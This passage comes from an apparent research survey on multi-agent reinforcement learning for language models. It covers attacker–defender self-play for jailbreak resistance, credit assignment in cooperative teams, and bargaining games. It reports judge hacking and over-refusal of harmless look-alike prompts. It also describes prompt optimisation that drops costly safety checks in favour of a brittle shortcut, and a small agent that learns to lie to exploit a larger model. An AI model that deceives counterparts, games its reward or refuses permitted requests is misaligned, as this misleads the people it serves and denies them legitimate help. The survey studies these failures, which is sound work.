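| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4% → 48.9% | 99.2% → 97.9% | 33.4% → 34.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2% → 37.2% | 99.2% → 96.9% | 36.9% → 38.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5% → 21.4% | 98.4% → 93.6% | 24.7% → 21.4% |

These are large improvements, though smaller than the "up to 95%" in the paper's abstract. That figure seems to come from plain harmful requests, where Llama's rate of harmful answers fell from 6.3% to 0.3%.

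Training on the game's rewards alone made the models worse at ordinary conversation. The 14B model's win rate fell to 21.0%, so Liu and colleagues also trained it to imitate the original model's answers to ordinary requests. This restored the win rate but raised the rate of harmful answers from 27.2% to the 37.2% in the table.

It is less clear how much the adapting attacker contributed. A 14B defender with the same imitation training but no attacker gave harmful answers to 50.5% of the WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 37.2% after self-play. For the 7B model, the figures were 56.6% and 48.9%. But on HarmBench, a separate collection of attacks, the rate was about 16% for both 7B defenders. The defender without an attacker also appears to have trained only on plain requests. Some of self-play's advantage may therefore come simply from training on disguised requests, which a fixed set could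 also provide.

### Dropping the zero-sum reward

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue that a zero-sum reward makes the attacker's task too easy. They want the defender to deflect harmful requests by offering safe, related information. Gibberish is a poor deflection, so an attacker rewarded for the defender's loss can win by making the defender produce gibberish.

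Their method, AdvGame, instead rewards the attacker when the defender complies with a harmful request. Invented scores out of 10 show the difference:

| Defender's output | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward if zero-sum | Attacker's reward in AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe deflection | 9 | −9 | 0 |
| harmful instructions | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the zero-sum reward, the attacker gets as much reward when the defender outputs gibberish as when it outputs harmful instructions. AdvGame gives the attacker no reward for gibberish. On harmless requests the goals are reversed, so the defender is rewarded for complying and the attacker for making it deflect.

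AdvGame also uses a separate model for each player. Paulus and colleagues argue that a model that can write harmful attacks if given the right instructions is not safe to release as the defender. They add that sharing weights could make the attacker refuse to attack.

One experiment compared AdvGame with Self-RedTeam on Qwen2.5-7B. In the simple version of AdvGame, the judge scores each answer and the models train with GRPO. In the full version, the judge compares two answers, and the training text comes from a copy of each model whose weights are a running average of that model's recent weights.

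| Measure | Original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame, simple | AdvGame, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | 69.6% | 41.1% | 22.3% | 8.5% |
| Harmful answers, HarmBench | 31.6% | 16.8% | 14.9% | 4.7% |
| Harmful answers, an attack that adapts to the model | 45.0% | 37.2% | 15.0% | 7.2% |
| Harmless look-alikes answered | 100% | 98.4% | 93.6% | 94.4% |
| Score on difficult ordinary requests | 55.5 | 52.2 | 51.5 | 61.3 |

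The full version of AdvGame is much safer than Self-RedTeam and refuses only slightly more often. The new reward and the separate models probably explain only part of the difference. Without the running average, AdvGame's rate of harmful answers on WildJailbreak rose from 8.5% to 49.5%, which is worse than Self-RedTeam's. With scores instead of comparisons, the rate was 30.8% even though the validation reward looked better, which suggests judge hacking.

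Training the attacker had a smaller effect. When the attacker learned only to write in the right format, the rate was 16.6% on WildJailbreak. On HarmBench it was 5.1%, compared with 4.7% for the full version.

Even the simple version differs from Self-RedTeam in its judge and computing budget, as well as in the game. Its judge was a general model with 32 billion parameters, while Self-RedTeam used a 7-billion-parameter classifier. Paulus and colleagues allowed each run up to 48 hours on 16 GPUs, while Self-RedTeam's runs took two to four hours on four GPUs of the same type. To find out whether the zero-sum reward matters, researchers would have to change only that reward.

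### Winning by refusing

*The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) points out that a useless defender can satisfy the theorem. Suppose the attacker sends only prompts to which no safe answer scores above 0. Refusing everything is then a best response, and the attacker can't lower a refusing defender's score below 0, so neither player gains by changing strategy. An ideal defender, which would answer every harmless request helpfully, also scores 0 against this attacker, so the reward at equilibrium is the same for both defenders.

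This is a sound objection to treating the equilibrium as evidence of a good model. It applies less directly to Self-RedTeam's training, because La Malfa and colleagues leave the starting requests out of their analysis. In training, half of those requests are harmless, and the attacker earns a bonus for keeping them harmless. A defender that refuses everything gives up two points on each harmless request.

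Still, some models refused much more often after training. When Liu and colleagues trained Llama without private reasoning, it gave harmful answers to only 2.4% of WildJailbreak's harmful prompts, but it answered only 52.8% of the harmless look-alikes. Using separate models for the attacker and defender, and a different reward, didn't prevent this. Llama's rate of answering harmless look-alikes fell from 98.8% to 69.9% with the full version of AdvGame, and to 45.6% with the simple version. LifelongSA, which also trains separate models, produced a defender that answered 11.2% of them.

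Paulus and colleagues attribute Llama's needless refusals to a weak attacker. If the attacker can't write harmless prompts that really look suspicious, the defender never learns to recognise them as harmless. They suggest adding a varied set of such prompts to the training data. An attacker must therefore be good at provoking needless refusals as well as harmful answers.

*Reflections and Fragments*, which researchers from both Self-RedTeam and *The Attacker in the Mirror* wrote, sets a different goal. It considers only defenders that never fail on safety and ranks each by how helpful it is in the harmless case it handles least helpfully. A defender that refuses everything therefore scores zero. Training can only approximate this goal, because no finite set of tests can establish that a language model never fails.

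### Shared or separate weights

La Malfa and colleagues also argue that an attacker who shares all its weights with the defender will stop putting pressure on it. Let r be the defender's reward. The combined update to the shared weights follows the average of

r · [∇ log π(answer | prompt) − ∇ log π(prompt)]

If the defender resists an attack and r is positive, the update makes the safe answer more likely and the attack less likely. If the attack succeeds and r is negative, the update makes the attack more likely and the harmful answer less likely. La Malfa and colleagues think these changes interfere with each other because both roles share the same weights, so the model ends up producing attacks it can already resist and neither role improves much.

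This doesn't follow from the formula alone. Two separate models would receive the same pushes, which are the right ones because the attacker learns to drop attacks that fail and the defender learns to drop responses that do harm. Sharing weights causes trouble only if learning to defend also makes the model worse at writing attacks. Since each role has its own instructions, a large model might keep the two skills separate. In the debate experiment of Kenton and colleagues, the generator and critic shared weights, and the critic still became more aggressive.

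*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) takes the opposite view and has the attacker and defender share weights. It presents the zero-sum reward as a safeguard against solutions in which both roles' rewards rise together. This would prevent the roles from colluding, but it would not keep the attacks from becoming weak.

The remedy of La Malfa and colleagues is to freeze the original model and train a small adapter for each role. An adapter is a set of extra weights, here equal to about 1–3% of the model's own, so training one role can't directly alter the other. The table gives the rate of harmful answers:

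| Model | Test | Original | Self-RedTeam (shared weights) | Separate adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | WildJailbreak | 94.9% | 88.5% | 72.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HarmBench | 24.1% | 15.6% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | WildJailbreak | 89.7% | 72.6% | 75.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HarmBench | 23.4% | 15.6% | 15.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | WildJailbreak | 84.5% | 66.1% | 70.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 11.9% | 5.6% | 9.3% |

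Adapters clearly helped the 3B model. Its average score on reasoning tests fell only slightly with adapters, from 74.5% to 73.8%, but dropped to 67.1% with shared weights. At 7B the safety results were mixed, and at 14B shared weights did better on most safety tests. Training was sometimes unstable, and some adapters began producing nonsense.

The adapters produced stronger attackers. Against the same original models, these attackers succeeded 35% of the time at 3B and 24% at 7B, compared with 18% and 9% for Self-RedTeam's attackers. This supports the claim that sharing weakens attacks. But at 7B the stronger attacker didn't make the defender clearly safer, so the claim that stronger attackers produce safer defenders holds only for the smallest model.

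The experiment also changed two things at once. It gave each role its own adapter, and it left most of the model's weights unchanged, whereas Self-RedTeam updates all of them. The 3B model may have benefited mainly from the second change. Comparing one adapter shared by both roles with two separate ones would show whether separating them helps.

### What the benchmarks can show about new attacks

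Scores from different papers aren't comparable, but comparisons within one paper are more reliable. The three papers report that Self-RedTeam's version of Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 48.9%, 41.1% and 72.6% of WildJailbreak prompts. These figures presumably differ because the papers used different judges and settings.

The tests with fixed prompts mostly measure resistance to known attacks. WildJailbreak supplied both the plain requests for training and the disguised ones for testing, so that test is close to the training data. HarmBench's 1,500 attack prompts come from existing methods, and many target older models such as Llama 2. A defender that resists these prompts has learned something general, since it didn't train on them, but they don't include attacks designed specifically against that defender.

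Attacks that adapt to the model are a better test, and the gains against them are less even. One such attack, which runs over several turns of conversation, succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B on 44 of 50 requests (88%) before Self-RedTeam training and 40 (80%) after it. Against an attack whose prompts are not readable text, the full version of AdvGame failed 25.3% of the time and Self-RedTeam 23.4%. Paulus and colleagues designed AdvGame only for readable attacks.

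A defender's record against its own training partner is even weaker evidence. In the training runs Liu and colleagues plot, the judge eventually rated nearly all of the defender's answers as harmless, but prompts from outside training drew many harmful answers from the finished models. The attacker had evidently missed many of the defender's weaknesses, and *TriPlay-RL* (2026) notes that attack patterns tend to become more alike during training.

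The theorem guarantees a safe answer to every prompt, whereas a benchmark measures an average. AdvGame's attack success rate on HarmBench is 4.7%. If each attack had that chance of success independently, someone who tried 50 of them would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.953⁵⁰, or about 91%. Real attempts aren't independent, but a low average can still coexist with a high risk from a persistent attacker.

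Most of these benchmarks also use single prompts, although a request that is harmless by itself can be harmful given what came before. *Reflections and Fragments* proves that a defender that sees only a fixed number of recent prompts cannot, in general, be both perfectly safe and useful, a weakness that single-prompt tests can't reveal.

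## Experiments that train teams on a shared reward

An attacker gains when the defender fails, whereas the members of a team can all receive the same reward for what they produce together. This removes the reason to compete, but it doesn't ensure that every agent learns to contribute, because the reward is the same whoever did the work.

### The training loop

*MAPoRL* (Park, Han and Guo, 2025) is an early example. Several language models answered a question independently and then discussed it over several turns. A verifier scored the final answer and the discussion, with extra reward for messages that corrected or persuaded others, and all the models trained on the resulting reward. Training each model alone did not produce effective collaboration.

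Later in 2025, a group at Northeastern University extended GRPO to teams in a method called MAGRPO. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook-style overview that has since added this work, explains how it maps language models onto a game. Each agent observes its own prompt, its whole response counts as one action, and all agents share one reward. A round of training goes roughly like this:

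1. The team attempts the same task several times, say four.
2. A program scores the result of each attempt.
3. As in ordinary GRPO, comparing each score with the group's average gives one advantage per attempt.
4. Every turn by every agent in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage.
5. Each agent's weights change according to its own turns.

Training a team on a shared reward requires a trustworthy score for the joint result, which is often unavailable for tasks such as writing or travel planning. *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead trained teams on comparisons between results. This worked nearly as well as training with well-defined rewards, and learning a reward model from the comparisons mostly worked better than training on them directly. But a team can hack a learned reward model, just as a single model can.

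### Giving credit to the wrong agent

Suppose agent A solves a mathematics problem and agent B checks the solution. Without dividing by the standard deviation, four attempts might give these advantages:

| A's solution | B's message | Team's reward | Advantage for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | "Looks good" | 1 | +0.5 |
| right | "Looks good" | 1 | +0.5 |
| wrong | "Looks good" | 0 | −0.5 |
| wrong | correctly points out the error, but A ignores it | 0 | −0.5 |

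B's approvals contributed nothing, but their advantages add up to +0.5, so training makes approval more likely. It makes the useful correction less likely.

Over many attempts, such errors tend to cancel. If A sometimes acts on B's corrections, making them will earn B a positive advantage on average, while approving everything will not. A shared reward therefore favors useful behavior from each agent, but each agent's effect is hard to detect among the others'. This noise could leave a useless agent unchanged for a long time, but it doesn't explain why training would make an agent contribute less than it did at the start.

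### Agents that stop contributing

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied ReMA, a system in which one agent plans and monitors the work and another carries out the reasoning. They found that the planning agent ended up doing nearly all the work. To measure an agent's influence, they blocked the model's attention to one of that agent's messages and recorded how much the predictions for the next message changed. During training, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, and it often wrote nothing or copied the planner.

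With a 7-billion-parameter model, the trained two-agent team averaged 52.0% on seven mathematics benchmarks, 3.1 points lower than a single agent trained with ordinary GRPO (55.1%).

Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to the training objective, which divides each attempt's update by its number of turns. If a two-turn attempt and a four-turn attempt both succeed with an advantage of +0.5, each turn gets a weight of 0.25 in the shorter attempt and 0.125 in the longer one. Training therefore favours actions that end the conversation early. Attempts with an idle agent tended to be shorter, so they received stronger reinforcement.

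The bias favours short conversations only when they succeed. Zhang and colleagues write that short attempts also do better among failures because they are penalised less, but under their formula each turn of a short failed attempt is penalised more. With an advantage of −0.5, each turn has a weight of −0.25 in the short attempt and −0.125 in the long one.

Removing the division helped, but not enough on its own. Zhang and colleagues also added a term to each step's advantage based on how much the step influenced the next one, averaged over similar steps in other attempts, and they let the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again. With all three changes, the 7B team averaged 58.4%, about 3 points above the single agent. Restoring the division lowered accuracy by 1.6 to 7.5 points on four benchmarks, and dropping the influence term lowered it by 1.8 to 10 points. However, influence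 is an imperfect measure of usefulness, because a misleading message can also have a large effect on what follows.

### Comparing each agent with the right baseline

In centralised training with separate execution, the training program has access to everything that happens in the team, but after training each agent acts only on its own observations. *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026) describes the group comparison as the centralised part of MAGRPO. The comparison requires the whole team's scores, which the agents don't need after training.

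In *Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization*, Qiu, Xu and Yue (2025) used a central critic model that reads the full transcript. They judged each agent's move against what the team would have achieved without it. Their trained team passed 74.6% of coding tests, compared with 68.1% for an existing two-agent system and 61.3% for a single model. Only about half of the 13-point gain over the single model can be credited to this training, and perhaps less, because the two teams also differed in design.

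Subtracting the team's average reward can be unfair to some agents. Suppose two of four attempts succeed, so the team's average is 0.5. A repair agent speaks in one successful attempt and both failed ones, because the team mostly calls on it when something has gone wrong. Its advantages are +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, which add up to −0.5, so training discourages its messages on balance, whatever they contain. If the program instead subtracts the agent's own average of 1/3, the advantages are +0.67, −0.33 and −0.33, which add up to zero. A method called Dr. MAS uses a separate average for each agent. According to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, it raised scores on mathematics tasks by 5.6% and trained stably where standard multi-agent GRPO diverged.

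*Stronger-MAS* (2025) groups responses by both agent and turn, so an opening plan is not compared with a later repair. On planning tasks, accuracy rose from a baseline of 14–47% to 96.0–99.5%. Gains on coding averaged only about 4 to 8 points.

### Asking what would have happened otherwise

Counterfactual credit compares the team's reward with the reward it would have received if one agent had acted differently while the others acted the same. In the solver and checker example, replacing "Looks good" with silence doesn't change the reward, so the checker gets no credit.

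*COSAC* (2026) tested this idea on four small Qwen models that answered multiple-choice science questions in turn, each seeing the earlier answers. When the team earned a reward only for agreeing on the right answer, counterfactual credit led to a final reward of 0.910, compared with 0.838 for multi-agent GRPO. This advantage makes sense, because one agent's mistake can spoil a consensus that the other three had reached. When the reward depended on individual correctness, GRPO finished slightly ahead, but within the error bars. The test used only ten questions.

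Removing one agent at a time can also give too little credit. If two agents can each solve a problem alone, removing either one leaves the reward at 1, so both get zero. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, avoids this by averaging the reward each agent adds over every order in which the agents could join the team. In this example, the first to join raises the reward from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing. Each comes first half the time, so each gets 0.5. An exact calculation has to consider every possible subset of the team, and there are 4 subsets for two agents and 1,024 for ten. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes a system that estimates the value from a sample of subsets.

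### Updating one agent at a time

When all agents update at once, each learns from attempts made with partners that have since changed. *SAT* (Sequential Agent Tuning; Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) updates the agents in turn. After the first agent changes, the program reweights the recorded attempts to reflect that agent's new behaviour, and the second agent learns from the reweighted data. A limit δ on the KL divergence keeps each agent close to its previous version.

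Xie and colleagues present this as a guarantee that the team's performance never gets worse. Their lower bound on the improvement subtracts a penalty for the change in the situations that agents encounter. Let A be the largest possible advantage and γ the discount factor. By their own formulas, one agent's update gives

largest possible gain = A√(2δ) / (1 − γ)

penalty = γA√(2δ) / (1 − γ)²

The penalty is γ/(1 − γ) times the largest gain. At γ = 0.9 it is nine times as large, and making δ smaller shrinks both by the same factor. So for any γ of 0.5 or more, the bound can't guarantee an improvement and only limits how much worse the team can get. Updating in turn may still work well in practice, but this theorem doesn't show that it will.

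The experimental results are also hard to interpret because the paper gives conflicting scores for the same team. According to the abstract, three 4B Qwen models beat Qwen3-32B on two sets of competition problems. The main table lists this team at 86.3% on the 2024 set, but in the text, that score belongs to a team of Llama models and the Qwen team's score is 70.3%. A later average of 56.5 for the Qwen team matches the lower results, since (70.3 + 63.4 + 35.9)/3 = 56.5. If the lower results are correct, the team's 70.3% is below the 81.4% listed for Qwen3-32B in its thinking mode.

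With this method, a developer can replace one agent with a stronger model without retraining the others. Xie and colleagues report that swapping in two 8B models raised the average score by 10.4%.

### Learning from what teammates wrote

The remedies so far assign one number to each message or turn. Teammates' later messages contain much more information than a single number, since they may identify exactly which step was wrong. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use that information in a method called OPSD4MAS, presented in *Turning Multi-Agent Communication into Token-Level Credit with On Policy Self Distillation*.

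In one of their examples, the problem requires factoring 2123. A solver, writing after a verifier, points out that 13 × 163 is 2119, whereas 2123 = 11 × 193. The training program adds this fact to the context of the verifier's earlier message and asks the model that wrote it how probable each token of that message now is. The credit for a token is

log π(token | context and later facts) − log π(token | context)

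If the token had a probability of 0.8 without the fact and 0.2 with it, its credit is log(0.2/0.8) ≈ −1.39. Training makes that token less likely while changing little else in the message. The program adds this signal to ordinary multi-agent GRPO and gives it less weight as training goes on. The trained agents never see future messages.

Teammates also make mistakes, so the choice of facts is crucial. An external model extracts facts from the next few messages. The first filter ranks them by whether attempts that followed them tended to succeed. The second removes one fact at a time and keeps it only if its effect on the earlier message mostly agrees with the team's reward, making tokens more likely after success and less likely after failure. Average accuracy on three mathematics competitions was:

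| Added to multi-agent GRPO | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| nothing | 49.6% |
| later messages as written | 33.2% |
| extracted facts | 42.6% |
| facts after the first filter | 43.0% |
| facts after both filters | 64.9% |

Using unfiltered messages made training much worse than ignoring the messages did. With both filters, the method beat multi-agent GRPO by an average of 8.9 points across six benchmarks.

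The second filter also limits what the method can correct. If a checker rightly points out an error and the team fails anyway, the filter favours facts that make the checker's words less likely. The method mostly adjusts how much credit or blame each of an agent's tokens gets for the team's result, and seldom corrects for a result that doesn't reflect how well the agent did. Part of the gain may also come from the external model, whose ability affects which facts it finds. Wang and colleagues tested the method only on mathematics, with one 4B model.

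*MAS-OPD* (2026) instead gets token-level credit from a separate teacher model. The teacher scores each token under the instructions for the agent's own role and under those for another role. Tokens that score higher under the agent's own role get more credit, which should help the agents specialise.

### One set of weights, one kind of behaviour

Some tasks require agents to specialise. In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, Mao and Perrault (2026) trained small language models to play three games on a shared team reward. In Cleanup, seven agents eat apples that grow only while some of the agents keep a river clean. In Overcooked, two cooks prepare and deliver soup. In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples from patches that die if picked bare.

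The untrained models scored zero when they had to choose individual movements, and training didn't help. Nearly every attempt scored zero, so there was no difference between attempts to learn from. Mao and Perrault then gave the models a menu of feasible actions such as "clean dirt", which a program carried out. With the menu, they compared one adapter shared by all agents with a separate adapter for each:

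| Game | One shared adapter | Separate adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanup (apples) | 0.10 | 93.25 |
| Overcooked (soups) | 2.25 | 6.80 |
| Commons Harvest (apples) | 90.44 | 95.68 |

With a shared adapter in Cleanup, the agents all behaved alike, so either everyone cleaned or everyone ate. With separate adapters, three agents ate, three cleaned without eating anything, and one barely moved. The cleaners could learn their role because they were rewarded for apples that others ate. Sharing an adapter did little harm in Commons Harvest, where no agent needs a special role.

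These comparisons used one training run each, and the agents had no role instructions. Kenton and colleagues' generator and critic did have role instructions, and they behaved differently despite sharing weights. *Stronger-MAS* also found that whether to share weights depends on the task.

### High reward with little cooperation

In the Overcooked kitchen, each cook could reach everything needed to make soup alone. After training, the cooks never handed each other anything. One chose to load onions 69% of the time and also handled the later steps, while the other chose to wait 72% of the time. Mao and Perrault call them a worker and an idler, and conclude that a rising reward doesn't show that a team cooperates.

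The conclusion is right, but the second cook probably helped. Working alone in the same kitchen, the first cook delivered four soups and the second delivered two. Together they averaged 6.8, which is close to the sum and well above the first cook's four. These numbers fit two cooks working separately at different speeds at least as well as they fit one cook doing everything.

In a second kitchen, one side had the ingredients and the other had the pots and the serving window. The trained team delivered 7.57 soups there, and each agent alone delivered none. So the same training method produced cooperation when the task required it.

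Reward can also understate what agents have learned. In Commons Harvest, the untrained agents killed all six apple patches about halfway through the game, while the trained agents kept about 2.5 alive to the end, with about two agents picking apples and the rest holding back. The number of apples picked rose only from 77 to 98, because most of the benefit of keeping patches alive would have come after the game ended.

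### Paying to warn a teammate

Checking for dangers that threaten someone else is a kind of work that a team can easily neglect. Malenfant's Dialogue Moral Hazard Game measures whether language models will do it at their own expense. Each of two agents has a set of options with visible values, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which. The game has four stages:

1. Each agent sees its own options.
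2. It either answers an easy question of its own, worth 0.35, or pays 0.10 to learn which of its partner's options is unsafe.
3. An agent that has checked can post a warning.
4. Each agent chooses an option. The best safe choice earns it 0.15, and the team earns a bonus if both choose correctly.

To isolate the incentive, Malenfant scripted the partner so that checking always secured the team bonus and not checking always lost it. The total bonus was 1 point, and the tested model received a share α of it. With a checking cost of k, its payoffs were

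- if it checks: 0.15 + α − k
- if it answers its own question: 0.15 + 0.35 = 0.50

A self-interested agent therefore checks only when its share exceeds 0.35 + k, which is Holmström's inequality with specific values filled in. At k = 0.10 and a share of α = 0.40, checking lowers the agent's net payoff by 0.05, even though it raises the team's by far more.

Malenfant recorded 3,015 decisions per model at nine different costs. Three models switched close to the predicted share:

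| Model | Average distance from prediction | Checks 0.05 below it | Checks at it | Checks 0.05 above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.013 | 0% | 68.9% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.024 | 0% | 2.7% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.030 | 14.8% | 100% | 100% |

Muse Spark 1.1 and Fable 5 checked more than half the time at every share and cost. Fable checked in 97.9% of the cases where checking lowered its own payoff, although it calculated the payoffs correctly. Opus checked in 46.3% of those cases. Opus rarely checked just below the boundary, so it must have checked more often at much lower shares. Its small average error therefore does not fully describe its behavior.

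A model's willingness to help was not fixed either. In the full game, which had no scripted partner, Fable checked only 5.6% of the time at a cost of 0.15. Sol still checked 70% of the time at a cost of 0.30, twice the cost at which a self-interested agent would leave the checking to its partner.

### When a better score means less checking

Malenfant then tried to improve the models' scores in the full game with GEPA, a prompt-optimisation method in which a model reviews its own attempts and scores and rewrites its instructions. The weights don't change, but the search favours whatever raises the score, as training would.

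With the new instructions, Muse's team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while its rate of checking fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. In this version of the game, the unsafe option always had the highest visible value. The new instructions reflected this pattern, so Muse chose the second-highest option instead of checking.

The scoring rule explains why the search abandoned checking. An agent that checks and chooses correctly scores 0.15 + 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.55. One that guesses the safe option from the pattern can also answer its own question, for a score of 0.35 + 0.15 + 0.50 = 1.00. As long as the pattern holds, checking is a waste of effort. Malenfant then changed the pattern without changing the prompts:

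| Muse's instructions | Highest value always unsafe | No pattern | Lowest value always unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 22.2% | 89.1% | 100% |
| optimised for the score | 100% | 12.5% | 0% |

Opus also reached 100% success in the original game with each of three optimised prompts, so the team score could not be used to tell them apart. When the pattern changed, the prompt that led Opus to check every time kept working, but the other two, which relied on the pattern, failed just as Muse's did.

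Malenfant did train the weights of several open models, but on example conversations and on rewards for matching the intended actions, not on the team's score. Imitating examples raised the team success rate of SmolLM3-3B from 0.9% to 64.7%. The much smaller Qwen3-0.6B learned to check 74.5% of the time, but its team success rate was only 0.7% because it hardly ever passed on what it had found. It remains untested whether reinforcement learning on the team's score would produce the same shortcut as GEPA, though the training would reward that shortcut in the same way.

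### Rewarding checks that make a difference

Malenfant's remedy, CREDIT, also optimises prompts. For each visible situation, it creates every version in which, for each agent, one of the two most attractive options is unsafe. This gives four versions for two agents. The versions look identical, so no rule based on visible values can solve them all.

CREDIT replays each version with and without the check and calculates how much the check added to the score after subtracting its penalties. The credit is the smallest gain across all versions, or zero if the agent didn't check in every one. If the gains were 0.3, 0.2, 0.4 and 0, the credit would be zero. The method first optimises the decision to check, then the warning, then the use of warnings, and finally all three together.

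With CREDIT's prompts, Muse and Opus checked every time and reached 100% success under all three patterns. Smaller models improved less. OLMo-7B checked 99% of the time under the original pattern, but its team succeeded in only 42% of games because the agents often failed to pass on or use the information.

The agents also kept checking when it was pointless. When the least attractive option is always unsafe, an agent can safely take the most attractive one without checking. Opus still checked every time, and no check led to a better result than the best one possible without checking. Under the scoring rule above, it scored 0.55 out of a possible 1.00. That lower score may be acceptable where missing a danger would do serious harm, but CREDIT doesn't teach an agent to judge when a check is worthwhile.

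It also requires a simulator in which the developer can change the hidden danger, replay the conversation and score the outcome. The number of versions doubles with each additional agent, from 4 for two agents to 1,024 for ten. For real work such as reviewing a large software change, a developer may not know what the hidden dangers are, let alone how to create matching versions of them.

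## Experiments that train agents with partly conflicting interests

Agents that work for different people can rarely be given a shared reward, and each will probably be rewarded during training for its own results. Several experiments have tested whether language models' initial tendency to cooperate persists under such training.

### Three games

Piche and colleagues trained pairs of agents on three games of ten rounds each. One is the prisoner's dilemma, with its name removed and its moves relabelled A and B so that a model can't just recall the textbook answer. In another, the agents split hats, books and balls. They know how much each of them values the items but can't talk. The researchers designed the last game, Trust-and-Split, to add communication.

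In each round of Trust-and-Split, two agents divide ten coins. The game privately gives each agent a different hand (rock, paper or scissors). A coin is worth 10 points to the agent with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each agent sends one message, and then both claim coins at the same time. If the claims add up to more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to them. After the split, the game reveals both hands and claims, so each agent can find out whether its partner lied.

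The agents do best together if they tell the truth and the winning hand takes everything. Each then averages 50 points per round, because it holds the winning hand half the time. The rules imply these averages, with A's points first:

| | B yields when it has the losing hand | B always claims everything |
|---|---|---|
| A yields when it has the losing hand | 50, 50 | 25, 52.5 |
| A always claims everything | 52.5, 25 | 27.5, 27.5 |

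Whatever its partner does, an agent gains 2.5 points per round by claiming everything and costs its partner 25.

### Naive training makes agents greedy

Piche and colleagues used naive multi-agent reinforcement learning to train open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Every model ended up playing greedily in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models cooperated enough at first to earn more than the payoff for mutual defection, but their payoffs gradually fell to that level. In the other two games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy play before becoming greedy, while the Llama and Gemma models started with low payoffs and went straight to greedy play.

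In Trust-and-Split, the greedy agents still told each other the truth about their hands and then claimed all the coins. Lying would presumably have earned them nothing, because a partner that always claims everything can't be persuaded to claim less.

Agents did learn to lie when a partner could be fooled. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen agent against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to earn more at the large one's expense. When it held scissors against rock, for example, it claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins. GPT-OSS-120B accepted such claims and used its reasoning for arithmetic instead of checking them. An agent trained against GPT-5 nano learned the same trick in a single run. More reasoning might have protected both partners, but the experiment shows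 that even a much smaller model can learn to exploit a fixed one by training against it.

### Training agents to reciprocate

Advantage Alignment, the low-compute form of opponent shaping described earlier, makes an agent more generous when the interaction has gone well for it and less generous when it has gone badly. Piche and colleagues made two main changes to use the method with language models.

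The first reduces the effect of luck. In a round of perfect cooperation, an agent gets 100 points or none depending only on its hand, which can hide the effect of its actions. The training program plays several complete games from the same random seed, so that the hands are the same in each, and compares an agent's return in one game with its average return in the others. This takes much less computation than sampling several alternatives at every turn of every conversation.

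The other change is the store of past versions, which supplied the agent's opponent in half of the games.

Both changes mattered, but in different games. Removing the comparison between matched games lowered the average payoff in Trust-and-Split from 41.3 to 27.0, and removing past opponents lowered the payoff in the splitting game from 111.4 to 82.7, about the level of greedy play. With both changes but no Advantage Alignment term, agents played greedily in every game. The strength of that term also needed tuning. If it was too strong, agents could increase the term's value by doing badly themselves, because a poor past result and harm to the partner both count as negative, and their product is positive.

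The table shows average points per round for the finished agents. The cooperators in the splitting game follow a fixed rule, while those in Trust-and-Split learned from a reward based on the sum of both agents' payoffs.

| Pairing | Splitting without talk | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| two greedy agents | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment / greedy | 82.0 / 86.5 | 26.2 / 30.0 |
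| Advantage Alignment / cooperator | 134.0 / 102.7 | 44.9 / 37.1 |
| cooperator / greedy | 68.3 / 141.7 | 17.5 / 50.6 |

The Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and lost little to greedy partners. They also exploited partners that always cooperated, so "reciprocal" describes them better than "kind".

The researchers then trained a new agent to maximise its own reward against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent in Trust-and-Split. Unlike the agent trained against GPT-OSS-120B, it learned to cooperate, because cooperation earns the most against a partner that responds to greedy play with greedy play. This is stronger evidence than the table because the new agent could search for weaknesses during training. However, the test covers only one kind of opponent, and Piche and colleagues offer no worst-case guarantee.

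The method is also unreliable. Two of the eight Trust-and-Split runs ended in greedy play. If those two earned 27.5, the other six averaged about 46, close to the maximum of 50. The failed runs developed a mismatch between the probabilities used to generate text and those used in training, and the models gradually stopped following the required format. All three runs with another model, Olmo 3 7B, failed under the same settings. Simply prompting a model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the two bargaining games.

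### Why rewarding the total leaves agents exploitable

Rewarding each agent with the sum of both agents' payoffs is simpler. In Trust-and-Split, two agents trained this way scored 49.9 points each when they played each other, the best result, but only 17.5 against a greedy partner.

One reason the agents give in is that they never met a greedy partner in training. The reward also favours giving in. Suppose an agent has the losing hand and its partner claims all ten coins. The total is 100 points if the agent claims nothing, but 55 if it also claims everything. Punishing greed lowers the total now, so it helps only if the partner later changes its behaviour, which a partner with a fixed greedy strategy never does.

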